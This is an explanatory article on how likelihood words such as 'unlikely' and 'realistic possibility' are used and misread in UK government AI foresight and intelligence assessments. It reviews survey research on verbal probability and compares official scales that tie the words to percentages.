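# Verbal probability language and AI-assisted drafting in government technology foresight

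## What government technology foresight is and how it states likelihood

Government technology foresight is the work that public bodies do to explore how a technology may develop, so that officials can plan before they know the outcome. It usually produces a foresight study, a report that normally does not give a single forecast. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now a prominent subject of these studies. Their writers mostly convey how sure they are with words such as "likely" or "almost certain" instead of percentages. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, increasingly help to write the sentences that contain these words. An expert's judgement can therefore change as it is put into words, drafted with software and perhaps summarised once or twice before an official acts on it.

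In Britain, the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), led by the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, does much of this work. In *A Brief Guide to Futures Thinking and Foresight* (2025), it defines foresight as the application of specific methods for thinking about the future. These methods include writing scenarios and horizon scanning, which is gathering intelligence about what may be coming. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), GO-Science's manual for policy teams, contrasts foresight, which allows for changes in how a system works, with forecasting. A forecasting model projects past trends forward under a fixed view of the system, so it becomes less reliable over longer periods as the system changes.

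### Assessments and scenario studies

Governments publish two kinds of documents about the future of AI: assessments of how likely something is, and scenario studies, which describe several futures and normally avoid ranking them.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber security agency, published a typical assessment in May 2025, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. It states how likely most of its judgements are. The NCSC judges that AI will "almost certainly" make elements of cyber intrusion more effective, and that if defences lag, there is a "realistic possibility" of critical systems becoming more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027. It considers fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely" up to 2027. These terms come from a published official scale that assigns each one a range of probabilities. Readers can therefore check such assessments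 afterwards, at least roughly. If fifteen of twenty events that the NCSC called unlikely happened, there would be a problem with how it judged likelihood.

No such check works on a scenario study. GO-Science developed five scenarios for AI in 2023, in time for that November's AI Safety Summit. It published them in April 2025 as the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2025), in a text dated January 2024. Officials use the scenarios to test how a proposed policy would fare in each future. A scenario can be useful for this without being probable. The best-known precedent comes from the oil company Shell, whose planners wrote scenarios in the early 1970s that included producer states restricting supply. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, a paper on automating scenario planning, recount that Shell's leadership had already worked through such a disruption when the 1973 embargo came.

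GO-Science insists that its scenarios are not predictions, and its update, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), puts the likelihood of each scenario outside the scope of the work. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, describes a persistent controversy among practitioners over whether scenarios should carry probabilities. Some want managers to treat all scenarios as equally likely and prepare for each, because they see scenarios as a way to get away from trend forecasts. Even "equally likely" is a probability claim, since it gives a slump in AI progress the same chance as a runaway advance. Critics of this approach answer that planners can and should attach probabilities, as long as everyone understands them as Bayesian, meaning degrees of belief that openly include assumptions, imagination and expert judgement.

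It would be hard to assign probabilities to the GO-Science scenarios as they stand. They are not mutually exclusive, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100%. GO-Science also accepts that none of them will describe the real future, so the probability of any one narrative, taken literally, is close to zero. A planner could still ask how likely the world is to resemble one scenario more than the other four. That seems a fair question, but the study does not address it.

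The two products are less distinct inside the documents. In its 2025 report, GO-Science gives no likelihoods for the scenarios but does give them in the surrounding evidence. It writes that the most advanced AI is "almost certain" to become more capable over the next few years, that a few companies are "likely" to stay at or near the frontier, and that many experts consider existential risks to be of "very low likelihood". These predictions appear within a few pages of the statement that the scenarios are not predictions.

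### How GO-Science built its scenario set

A scenario set is the small group of contrasting futures that a foresight study describes. The 2023 set is a good example because GO-Science published the count at each stage.

The team began with desk research and expert workshops, which produced a list of 27 sub-uncertainties, from compute constraints to public sentiment. It grouped these into five critical uncertainties, factors that are important to the future of AI and hard to predict. They are the capability of AI systems, who owns and can access them, how safe they are, how widely people use them, and the geopolitical context. For each one, the team wrote two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. For capability, the low outcome is gradual improvement in systems that respond when called on, under human oversight, and the high outcome is an early artificial general intelligence that sets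 its own goals and improves itself. GO-Science acknowledges that two outcomes per factor is "an unrealistically binary simplification", but says it was the only way to reach a manageable number of futures.

Five critical uncertainties with two outcomes each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. To reduce that number, the team used morphological analysis, which checks whether each outcome could coexist with every other. The GO-Science toolkit shows this as a grid in which the workshop writes "No" for each pair that could not. A "No" between outcomes of different uncertainties eliminates the eight combinations that contain both, because the other three uncertainties can still go either way (2³ = 8). Four such entries can reduce the 32 combinations to 13 if each links one uncertainty to the next.

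The team had thirteen scenarios left, and experts voted to keep five. They chose scenarios that were sufficiently diverse and interesting, without considering likelihood. Their selection is therefore no evidence that these five scenarios are more probable than the eight that were rejected.

GO-Science scored each finished scenario from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on each critical uncertainty. "Unpredictable Advanced AI" and "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" both score 5 for capability. The first has wide-open access (5) and the lowest safety score (1), while the second has tightly controlled access (1), fairly good safety (4) and the highest score for use (5). "AI Disrupts the Workforce" combines strong capability (4) with equally tight control of access (1) and the best safety score in the set (5). In "AI 'Wild West'", almost anyone can access middling systems (3). "AI Disappoints" has the weakest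 systems (1) and the most global cooperation (3).

Half of the 32 starting combinations had high global cooperation, yet none of the five published scenarios scores above 3 on it. This is probably because the team deliberately left out largely benign futures and assumed no new intervention by the UK government, so that officials would have problems to solve. The method therefore gives officials no grounds to conclude from the five scenarios that cooperation will be poor. For the 2026 update, GO-Science kept the broad method but split off labour displacement as a sixth critical uncertainty. That update includes a future with strong cooperation.

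Abdelwahed and colleagues point out that a workshop can consider only as many factors as time allows. The evidence that scenario planning reduces experts' tunnel vision is mixed. GO-Science consulted over 70 experts but still warns that its 2023 exercise may have missed some evidence and perspectives because it was done quickly.

### Possible, plausible and probable

Foresight writers distinguish between possible, plausible and probable futures more sharply than everyday English does. In *The Futures Cone, use and history*, Voros (2017) calls a future possible if it might happen given knowledge that people do not yet have; warp drive is the example. A plausible future could happen given the current understanding of physical laws and social processes. A probable future is likely to happen, usually because current trends point towards it. Every probable future is therefore plausible, and every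 plausible future is possible, but not the reverse. Voros treats all these categories as subjective judgements made in the present, so a future can move from one to another over time. The Apollo 11 Moon landing, for example, was once "preposterous" and passed through most of the categories before it happened.

Plausibility here is a threshold that a scenario either meets or does not. GO-Science calls a scenario plausible when the experts it spoke to generally felt that it could happen. Abdelwahed and colleagues add that a plausible scenario need not be likely and that plausibility does not rank scenarios. An event with a 3% chance and an event with a 60% chance can both be plausible. A writer who says in a scenario that AI "could" displace many workers is therefore claiming only that the story is coherent. But in ordinary prose, "could" is also a vague expression of probability. Voros uses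 "might" for possible futures and "could" for plausible ones, a distinction that few officials are likely to notice.

### Likelihood terms and the preference for words

A likelihood term is a word or phrase that states how probable something is. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a review of the ways people express uncertainty, gives examples including "unlikely", "possibly" and "almost certain". Forecasters can instead give a number between 0 and 100%, which makes the claim unambiguous and lets other people use it in calculations. But a number does not make the underlying judgement any better. The same review cites studies in which people's intuitive numerical estimates were poorly calibrated and overconfident.

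In *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?*, Juanchich and Sirota review explanations for why writers express probability in words, and find most of them incomplete. One explanation is that words come more naturally than numbers. English-speaking children do learn "maybe" at about four and a half and "percent" only after eight, but there are no data for the broader claim that the human mind evolved to handle uncertainty in words. Another explanation is tact. Words convey an attitude as well as a probability, and Dhami and Mandel note in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* that they let a speaker save face and can subtly influence what the listener thinks and does. There is little support for the suggestion that forecasters choose vague words to escape blame. In an earlier experiment that Juanchich and Sirota describe, basketball experts used words no more often when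 their listeners stood to win or lose money on the prediction.

Juanchich and Sirota suggest that the choice between words and numbers depends on where the uncertainty comes from. In their first experiment, they asked about fifty people to help an interviewer with a quiz. Some questions involved missing knowledge (is the Luster a Norwegian fish?), some a person's disposition (would someone give blood if a neighbour asked?) and some chance (will a die show an even number?). People answered in words 83% of the time when they lacked knowledge and 75% of the time when the outcome depended on a person, but only 36% of the time for dice and cards. The gap shrank greatly in a later experiment that held the precision of the uncertainty constant, so vagueness seems to explain much of the difference.

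Forecasts about AI sit almost entirely at the vague end. They depend on discoveries that nobody has made and on the decisions of companies and states, and nothing in them resembles a die. One would expect their writers to prefer words even if they had nothing to hide. Readers may not thank them for it: in a 1993 study that Juanchich and Sirota cite, 45% of participants usually preferred to give their own opinions in words, while 70% preferred to receive other people's as numbers. (Among medical patients the preference for numbers was much weaker.)

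### What a language model does

A language model is an AI system that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. It assigns a probability to every candidate, picks one and adds it to the text. Developers first train the model on very large amounts of text. In a later stage, called post-training, they shape its answers to human preferences and instructions. They give it examples of good answers, collect ratings of its own attempts from people or other models, and adjust it to make the kind of answer that raters favour more probable. Raters can favour an answer for its measured tone as well as for its accuracy.

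Suppose a language model is completing the sentence "Fully automated attacks by 2027 are" and gives the word "unlikely" a probability of 70%. That figure measures how well the word continues the sentence, not the chance that the attacks won't appear by 2027.

### One judgement from expert to decision

The NCSC judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely" by 2027 but published no figure. An analyst who had read the intelligence might put the chance at 30% (a figure invented for this example) and write "unlikely". Readers would then not see the 30%, and would have to look up the word in the official scale to find even the range it came from.

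Once the likelihood term is in a draft, the surrounding sentences affect how readers interpret it. The NCSC follows its judgement by stating that skilled attackers will need to stay involved but will "almost certainly" keep experimenting with automating parts of an attack. The judgement also depends on its qualifiers. If an editor or a language model shortens "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" to "automated cyber attacks", the sentence makes a different and much bolder claim with the same likelihood term.

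Summaries can leave out a judgement or make it seem more certain. The NCSC opens its assessment with a list of key judgements, the part a busy official is most likely to read, and omits the judgement on fully automated attacks from that list. In the body, it writes that AI is "likely" to make cyber security at scale increasingly important. In the key judgements, it mentions this growing importance in a sentence that begins by stating that there will "almost certainly" be a digital divide. The two passages do not strictly contradict each other, since "almost certainly" applies to the divide, but a quick reader will come away more certain from the summary than from the body. Retelling can also distort a message. Salmen, Dhami and Fiedler (2021) studied how people retold messages from official documents on politics, the environment, public health and the economy, and reported in a conference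 poster that numbers were more likely than words to be passed on accurately and without bias.

An official then reads "unlikely" and forms a numeric reading, which is the probability or range of probabilities that a reader attaches to a likelihood term. Suppose the official does not consult the scale and takes the word to mean 10%, which is below the scale's range for it. The official must decide whether to spend £10 million on a defence that would avert a £50 million loss if the attacks came. On a simple expected-cost calculation, the defence is worth buying if the chance of attack exceeds 10/50, or 20%. At the analyst's 30%, the expected loss is £15 million, so the official should buy it. At 10%, the expected loss is £5 million, so the official turns it down despite trusting the analyst completely.

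## How differently people read the same likelihood word

The analyst and the official in that example differ by 20 percentage points over the word "unlikely". In 1951, American intelligence officers differed by three times as much. That March, a joint estimate by the US intelligence agencies concluded that a Soviet bloc invasion of Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that settled the wording, describes what followed in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which jolted the chairman, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had had in mind when they agreed to the wording. Their answers ranged from about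 20% to 80%.

Kent writes that the disagreement inside the board perhaps shook him more than the misunderstanding with the State Department. This was the twenty-ninth estimate in the series, and he wondered whether the board had spent five months agreeing only on sentences. That could happen because two people who put the odds at 20% and 80% can both sign "serious possibility", whereas they would have to argue about a number. Kent proposed a table that tied a handful of phrases to odds. Some colleagues, whom he nicknamed the "poets", resisted because they thought that writing about speculative matters could convey only a general idea. He conceded to them that many readers are poets too and will miss a writer's careful precision.

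### Intelligence readers

Kent's evidence came from informally questioning colleagues. David Wark ran a larger survey for *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, with replies from 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. For each of 41 expressions, the analysts marked the chances it conveyed on a scale from 0 to 100, in steps of ten, or chose "Not Applicable". The policy officers answered a shorter version. Wark counted an expression as having a consensus if at least 70% of people answered within 10 points of the most common answer.

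Sixteen of the 41 expressions passed. They included "probably", which 90% of analysts placed within 10 points of 75%; "likely", which 83% placed near 70%; and "unlikely", which 80% placed near 20%. "Serious possibility" failed, with only 49% of analysts near the most common answer and two separate peaks in the replies. "Possibly", "could" and "might" also failed.

Wark also found that policy officers tended to assign the expressions lower probabilities than analysts did, which fits the chairman's reaction in 1951. The most common answer for "highly likely" was 90% among analysts and 80% among policy officers. For many other expressions, including "unlikely", the most common answer was the same in both groups.

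The survey probably overstates how comfortable intelligence readers were with numbers because, as Wark suspected, people who disliked the idea did not return the form. The scoring also hid some vagueness, because Wark recorded the average when someone marked several values. A person who thought "possible" covered everything from 10% to 90% was recorded as 50%, the same as someone who meant even odds.

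In the 1970s, Barclay and colleagues gave officers from NATO countries sentences that differed only in the likelihood term. The University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words* quotes Barclay as saying that the officers were clearly not using Kent's scale, although they were familiar with it. The chart of their answers still circulates widely.

Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, asked 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets to convert likelihood terms into percentages. Each participant saw a chart of twelve people, identified only by letters and linked to a central point. The term on each link expressed another analyst's view of how likely that person was to belong to an insurgent group. Nothing else on the chart could influence the answers, yet the highest and lowest answers for a term were 64 percentage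 points apart on average. Readings of "remote chance" ranged from 5% to 65%.

That 64-point figure sounds worse than it is, since a single eccentric answer at either end can produce it. The participants were also reading English as a foreign language. (The researchers tried replacing the words with darker or thicker lines, and people disagreed about those just as much.)

### Stable averages, scattered readers

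Likelihood terms seem fairly dependable if one looks only at averages. Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, collected the average readings of 52 expressions from 20 studies of students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the averages varied only modestly from study to study. They were regular enough to support a simple rule that adding "very" moves a term's average halfway to the end of the scale. If "likely" averages 70%, "very likely" should average about 85%.

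The exception was "possible", which meant distinctly different things to different people. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), which draws on this synthesis and later work, people use and understand the word to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. This is because, as Kent had already seen, some people call a thing possible if it is neither certain nor impossible, without implying any odds. Others mean low odds, say below 40, 30 or 20%, so averaging across both groups gives a figure that neither group means.

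Averages can also hide disagreement over words that cause no such split. The largest recent dataset comes from an online quiz by Adam Kucharski, which over 5,000 people took (Kucharski, *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*). Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, tabulated the answers of 5,174 of them, who each gave a percentage for 19 phrases. The table below shows results for some of these phrases next to the Dutch medians. The middle 80% leaves out the lowest and highest tenth of answers.

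| Likelihood term | Quiz: median | Quiz: middle 80% of readers | Dutch analysts and cadets: median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% | 90–99% | 95% |
| Highly likely | 90% | 75–95% | 85% |
| Likely | 75% | 60–85% | 70% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% | 60% |
| Could happen | 40% | 15–60% | not asked |
| Unlikely | 20% | 5–30% | 30% |
| Highly unlikely | 5% | 1–20% | 10% |
| Remote chance | 5% | 1–20% | 30% |

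The two groups had little in common, yet their medians are within ten points of each other for every term except "remote chance", perhaps because the idiom is unfamiliar in Dutch. Both groups had a median of 60% for "realistic possibility". Quiz readers disagreed most about that phrase, and the middle 80% of their answers spanned 55 points. When the NCSC applied it to the vulnerability of critical systems, some readers will have understood a one-in-four risk and others a four-in-five risk.

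Scenario writers may use "could" to mean only that something is plausible, but the typical quiz taker read "could happen" as a 40% chance. The quiz required a number for every phrase, though, so nobody could answer that "could" implied no probability.

The quiz-takers had volunteered for a quiz about probability words, and most were educated native English speakers from Britain and the United States. A more mixed readership would probably disagree more.

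Average readings can also vary between studies. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review of 33 studies of lay people, found averages from 7% to 21% for "rare" and from 34% to 71% for "common". Health studies cover side effects, diseases and treatments whose usual frequencies differ widely, which may explain much of the variation.

The apparent size of the disagreement depends heavily on how it is measured. In *Words Representing Numeric Probabilities in Medical Writing Are Ambiguous and Misinterpreted* (2021), Ott asked 131 American-trained physicians what numbers they attached to 27 words, and reported agreement below 38% for 25 of them. Ott's detailed results show only 22 words below 38%, with "certain" at 38% and "average", "impossible", "never" and "always" above it. Hardly anyone would use those last four words to express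 doubt.

Agreement here means giving exactly the most common answer, so answers of 70% and 75% count as disagreement. For "probably", the most common answer was 75% among both Ott's physicians and Wark's analysts. Only 17% of the physicians gave that exact figure, while 90% of the analysts came within 10 points of it. The two professions may differ somewhat, but most of this difference must come from how agreement was scored. The physicians' answers did vary considerably for some words. For "possible", the average was 35%, with a standard deviation of 23 points.

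Writers mostly can't predict which readers will take a likelihood word to mean a higher or lower probability. Kucharski found that Americans gave estimates about 1.03 times those of Britons for the same phrase, and that people aged 55 to 64 gave about 0.97 times those of people aged 35 to 44. Education showed some trend. In *Verbal probabilities*, an experiment by Wintle and colleagues, more numerate people came somewhat closer to the official American meanings, but the correlation was only 0.25. Most of the variation is therefore between people who are similar on these measures, so a department can't remove it by writing for a particular audience.

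### Vagueness within one person

Most people think of a likelihood word as covering a range of probabilities rather than a single number, and they can give the lowest and highest values when asked. Wallsten and Budescu (1995), in *A review of human linguistic probability processing*, report that in one experiment the typical range was about 10 percentage points wide for "almost certain" and over 50 for "possible".

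A range still implies that a word fits every probability inside it equally well. Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986), in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, instead asked how well a word fits each probability and plotted the results as a membership curve. The curve's height at each probability runs from 0 (the word does not describe it at all) to 1 (the word describes it perfectly). If the curve for "unlikely" has a height of 0.5 at 30%, the word describes a 30% chance moderately well. The height measures fit, so it does not mean that the speaker has a 50% chance of meaning 30%, and the area under the curve need not equal 1.

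Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox (1987), in *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases*, explain how to measure such a curve without ever mentioning a number. A participant sees a word on a screen above two wheels of chance, each divided into a red and a yellow part. The yellow share is the probability. The participant moves an arrow towards the wheel that the word describes better, and further if the difference seems larger. Call the arrow's position R, where 1 is all the way to wheel i, 0 is all the way to wheel j and 0.5 is no preference. The researchers convert it into a score that runs from −1 to +1:

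D(i, j) = 2R(i, j) − 1

Suppose a reader compares wheels of 5%, 23% and 41% for the word "unlikely". (The researchers used six wheels per word; these answers are invented.) The reader prefers 23% to 41% with a score of 0.8, 23% to 5% with a score of 0.2, and 5% to 41% with a score of 0.6. Each preference counts as a minus for the losing wheel, and a wheel scores 0 against itself. The averages are then:

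- 23%: (0.8 + 0.2 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.33
- 5%: (0.6 − 0.2 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.13
- 41%: (−0.8 − 0.6 + 0) / 3 ≈ −0.47

Shifting and stretching these to run from 0 to 1 gives heights of 1 for 23%, 0.75 for 5% and 0 for 41%. For this reader, "unlikely" fits 23% best, fits 5% fairly well, and fits 41% worst of the three.

Rapoport and colleagues measured the curves of 20 graduate students in two sessions, usually a day or two apart. Each student's curves changed little between sessions, with an average correlation of 0.86, but differed substantially from other students' curves. When students rated one wheel at a time instead of comparing two, their curves had similar shapes but were often higher, which makes the words look vaguer.

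The shape of a curve can matter for policy. In a 1990 experiment that Wallsten and Budescu describe, 25% of the curves for "unlikely" fell steadily from the lowest probability, so the smaller the chance, the better the word fitted. Another 67% rose to a peak and then fell. People with the falling curve would call a one-in-a-thousand catastrophe "unlikely", but to many of those with a peaked curve, the word would suggest a chance that should be taken more seriously. A survey that asked for a single number could miss this difference, because two such people could give the same number for "unlikely".

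The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that individuals are generally consistent in how they interpret likelihood words but differ from each other, although some researchers dispute that individuals are consistent. When Dhami and colleagues repeated four of the terms, participants gave the same answer 84% of the time. This figure may overstate their consistency, because both copies of a word were on the same chart and anyone who noticed could match the answers. Consistent answers also don't show that a word has a precise meaning for someone. A person who answers 70% for "likely" twice may still think the word is fine for 60% or 80%.

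### Context

Readers also interpret a likelihood word differently depending on the event it describes. The best-studied influence is the base rate, which is how common the reader thinks the event is. In an experiment by Wallsten and colleagues, weather forecasters took "chance" to mean 39% on average when it described the likelihood that a footballer's twisted ankle was sprained rather than broken, a very common outcome. They took it to mean only 18% for severe, life-threatening effects of a flu injection, which are rare. Their employer allowed "chance" in rain forecasts only for probabilities of 30, 40 or 50%, but they did not carry that definition over to medicine.

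(Language models may share the habit. Earlier research cited in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that a model's prior beliefs about a statement distort the number it gives for the likelihood term.)

The evidence on severity is less clear. Wallsten and Budescu describe a 1990 study by Weber and Hilton in which people read higher probabilities into the same word when the medical outcome was worse. Serious illnesses are usually rarer than mild ones, though, so the effects of severity and rarity are hard to separate. In another study, cancer patients read the words similarly whether the side effect of a blood transfusion was illness or death. Whether the outcome is welcome seems to matter. In a French study, people gave higher numbers to the same expressions when they described a child's chances of passing a test than the chances of failing it.

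People also interpret a likelihood word differently when someone else has chosen it. In two experiments that Wallsten and Budescu review, people who received a verbal forecast read it as closer to 50% than the forecaster had intended. In one of them, people's membership curves were also broader for words chosen by someone else than for words they had chosen themselves. Even an unedited forecast therefore tends to seem less confident to readers than a confident forecaster intended.

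Researchers disagree about how much context matters. Mosteller and Youtz call its effects mild, while Wallsten and Budescu call them pervasive. Wark put some of the expressions into sentences from real intelligence documents, with the names changed, and the most common answers stayed within 10 points of those for the words alone. Both views may fit their own evidence, since ordinary sentences do not move the average reading far, while the sprained ankle and the deadly injection were chosen to be very different. Context can also increase disagreement among readers without moving the average. Two studies, one with political forecasters and one with students, found that readings of most expressions varied more within a specific context than without one.

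This is a problem for forecasts about AI because there is no record of how often AI systems escape human control, as there is for how often an injection causes severe effects. Readers have to supply their own base rates, which differ widely. When GO-Science reports the view of many experts that existential risks are of "very low likelihood", a reader who finds the idea far-fetched will probably take that as nearly zero, while one who expects rapid progress may take it as several per cent. If severity raises the probability readers assign to a word, as Weber and Hilton found, it would counteract the effect of the event's rarity, but these studies don't show which effect would be larger.

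### Direction

Likelihood terms differ in directionality as well as in the numerical probabilities they convey. The psychologists Teigen and Brun suggested that most such terms are either positive or negative. As Budescu, Karelitz and Wallsten explain in *Predicting the directionality of probability words from their membership functions* (2003), a positive term encourages people to think of reasons why the event will happen, and a negative one of reasons why it won't.

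Suppose one adviser writes that there is "a small chance" of fully automated cyber attacks by 2027, and another writes that such attacks are "doubtful". An official might read both as 15%. But the first sentence naturally continues with "because attackers are already automating parts of the work", which sounds like an argument for paying for a defence now. The second naturally continues with "because skilled people still have to run them", which sounds like an argument for waiting. If the official's own calculation is close to break-even, the choice of phrase could decide whether the defence is funded now.

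The adviser may not have intended to recommend anything, but readers may take a recommendation from the word itself. Dhami and colleagues list this among the problems with likelihood terms in intelligence, where analysts are supposed to stay neutral on policy. Agreeing on what the word means in numbers would not fix this, since no one in this example disagrees about the number.

Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz found in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* that people mostly place positive expressions such as "likely" closer to 50% than their negatives. Wark's analysts followed the same pattern, putting "likely" at 70% and "unlikely" at 20%. On those figures, changing "the safeguard is unlikely to fail" to "the safeguard is likely to work" lowers the implied chance of it working from 80% to 70%, although the edit seems to change only the tone.

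When a forecast is about an amount, writers and readers can also differ on which part of the range "possible" refers to. *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain* (Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon, 2013) discusses experiments that ask people which outcome they associate with a term, rather than which probability. Given a range of scores, people tend to connect "possible" with the top and "certain" with the bottom. If a foresight study states that it is possible for AI to automate 40% of the tasks in an occupation, 40% may well be the most that its writers can imagine, but a reader could easily take it for their central estimate.

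### Does a consistent ranking rescue the words?

Defenders of likelihood terms can accept that readers assign different percentages to the same word and still argue that the terms are informative, because people rank them in the same order. On this view, exact percentages don't matter as long as every reader knows that "likely" means more probable than "unlikely".

There is decent evidence that people rank these terms in a similar order. Among the Dutch participants, 98% generally gave higher numbers to terms meant to convey higher probabilities. Kong, Barnett and Mosteller (1986), in *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability*, compared their results for seven expressions with those of an earlier study and found different numbers but the same order. In Kucharski's quiz, nobody thought "almost no chance" was more probable than "will happen".

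People agree less on how to rank words that are close together in likelihood. The 98% refers to an upward slope across all the terms, which leaves room for local reversals. The Dutch median for "remote chance", for example, was three times that for "highly unlikely". *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), also cites research in which readers reversed the intended order of terms on the climate panel's likelihood scale. Kucharski's *CAPphrase* explains that each quiz participant also compared pairs of phrases directly. Participants split almost evenly on whether "could happen" or "might happen" was more probable, so writers can't rely on these two phrases to signal different degrees of likelihood.

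Experiments probably also make the ranking look tidier than it is in practice. The Dutch chart showed every term at once, so participants could adjust their answers to be consistent, whereas someone reading a government report may meet "likely" on page 4 and "realistic possibility" on page 31. In a study that Wallsten and Budescu cite, people distinguished 19 phrases better and agreed more when the list was in order than when it was shuffled.

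Even a perfect ranking of the words would leave out most of what an official needs. A reader at the low edge of the quiz's middle 80% reads "unlikely" as 5% and "likely" as 60%, while a reader at the high edge reads them as 30% and 85%. Both rank the words in the same order, but they can reach different decisions. In the earlier example, a £10 million defence against a £50 million loss is worth buying if the chance of an attack exceeds 20%. If the report calls the attack "unlikely", the low reader expects a loss of £2.5 million and declines the defence, while the high reader expects a loss of £15 million and buys it.

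The readers also disagree when a forecast has several steps, as scenarios usually do. If a future depends on two independent developments that are both "likely", the low reader should give it a 0.60 × 0.60 = 36% chance and conclude that it probably won't happen, while the high reader should give it a 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 72% chance and conclude that it probably will.

Ranking likelihoods works for some decisions. If two threats would do equal damage and cost the same to prevent, and there is money to stop only one, both readers should deal with the "likely" one first, even if they disagree about what percentage "likely" means. But this works only if the same person, or people with the same vocabulary, wrote both judgements. In one experiment, 20 people used 111 different phrases to describe 11 probabilities. An official who compares "a good chance" in one department's report with "a realistic possibility"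 in another's has no shared ranking to rely on.

Ranking risks by likelihood alone fails when the damage differs, and the AI risks that worry governments most combine severe damage with low or disputed probability. Suppose a "likely" attack would cost £50 million and an "unlikely" one £500 million. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 60% and "unlikely" to mean 5% expects to lose £30 million from the likely attack and £25 million from the unlikely one, so the likely attack comes first. A reader who takes the same words to mean 85% and 30% expects to lose £42.5 million and £150 million, so the unlikely attack comes first.

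## Official scales that tie words to numbers, and how well they work

Agencies publish probability scales so that one reader doesn't take "unlikely" to mean 5% while another takes it to mean 30%. Intelligence services, climate scientists and food safety regulators all have such scales. But the scales differ, and in experiments many readers kept to their own meanings even when they could click to see the official ones.

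### From Kent's table to Directive 203

Sherman Kent's first attempt at a scale failed because he started with the words. He and a colleague, Max Foster, picked eleven phrases that seemed to differ in strength and attached odds to each. They soon decided that intelligence evidence could not support eleven distinctions and that readers would not notice them. They then started with the numbers and used five steps, each with a margin, such as 75% "give or take about 12%" for "probable". They reserved "possible" for events that analysts could not put odds on, and they banned modifiers so that analysts would no longer write "serious possibility".

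Kent wanted readers to notice that an "unlikely" event could still happen. He explained that if analysts wrote in an estimate that Castro was unlikely to try to shoot down an American U-2 spy plane, there was still about a 25% chance that he would.

Kent's colleagues never agreed to make his table official, and people kept adding synonyms. By 1964, his list for "probable" included "we believe" and "we estimate", which few readers would have taken to mean 75%. Some of the new phrases came from senior officials, and Kent asked who would tell a presiding general that his handwritten revision broke the rules.

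The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, later printed Kent's table inside the cover of its estimates. Samuel Wilson, who became its director in 1976, wondered why analysts could not give percentages as weather forecasters did. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) recounts a trial that DIA began in January 1976. Selected reports gave a percentage for the probability of a judgement and a letter from A to C for the analyst's confidence in the sources. DIA then surveyed 750 readers, and 128 replied. Most of them liked the percentages, though people who cared about the subject were probably more likely to reply. Few liked the letters, and DIA dropped them. The percentages lasted at least another year, and Marchio thinks they faded largely because the officials who had pushed for them left.

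Interest in such scales revived after US agencies wrongly concluded in 2002 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. From 2005, national estimates included an explanatory box that ranked the terms from "remote" to "almost certainly", without numbers. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies, added numbers in January 2015 in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The directive set seven probability ranges, each with two interchangeable terms, so "likely" and "probable" both mean 55–80%.

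It is unclear how closely analysts follow the directive. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who wrote and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used the directive's scale. The analyst proposes four steps instead of seven because nobody can judge human behaviour to within five percentage points. The scale demands less precision than that, since five of its seven ranges are 10 to 25 points wide. It is more worrying that if analysts write "likely" without consulting the scale, a reader who looks the word up will find a range the writer never had in mind.

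### The same word on four scales

Britain's "probability yardstick" also comes from military intelligence. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for British analysts, gives the current version in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). For the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out a scale with seven main terms.

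The table below compares these scales with Kent's. His ranges are his percentages plus or minus his margins, and the US column shows only the first of the two rows of terms.

| Kent, 1964 | US: ODNI, 2015 | UK: PHIA, 2025 | IPCC: Mastrandrea and colleagues, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: >0 to ≈5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| no term | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: ≈10 to ≈20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
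| Probably not: 20–40% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: ≈25 to ≈35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Chances about even: 40–60% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: ≈40 to <50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Probable: 63–87% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: ≈55 to ≈75% | Likely: 66–100% |
| no term | Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: ≈80 to ≈90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain: 87–99% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: ≈95 to <100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

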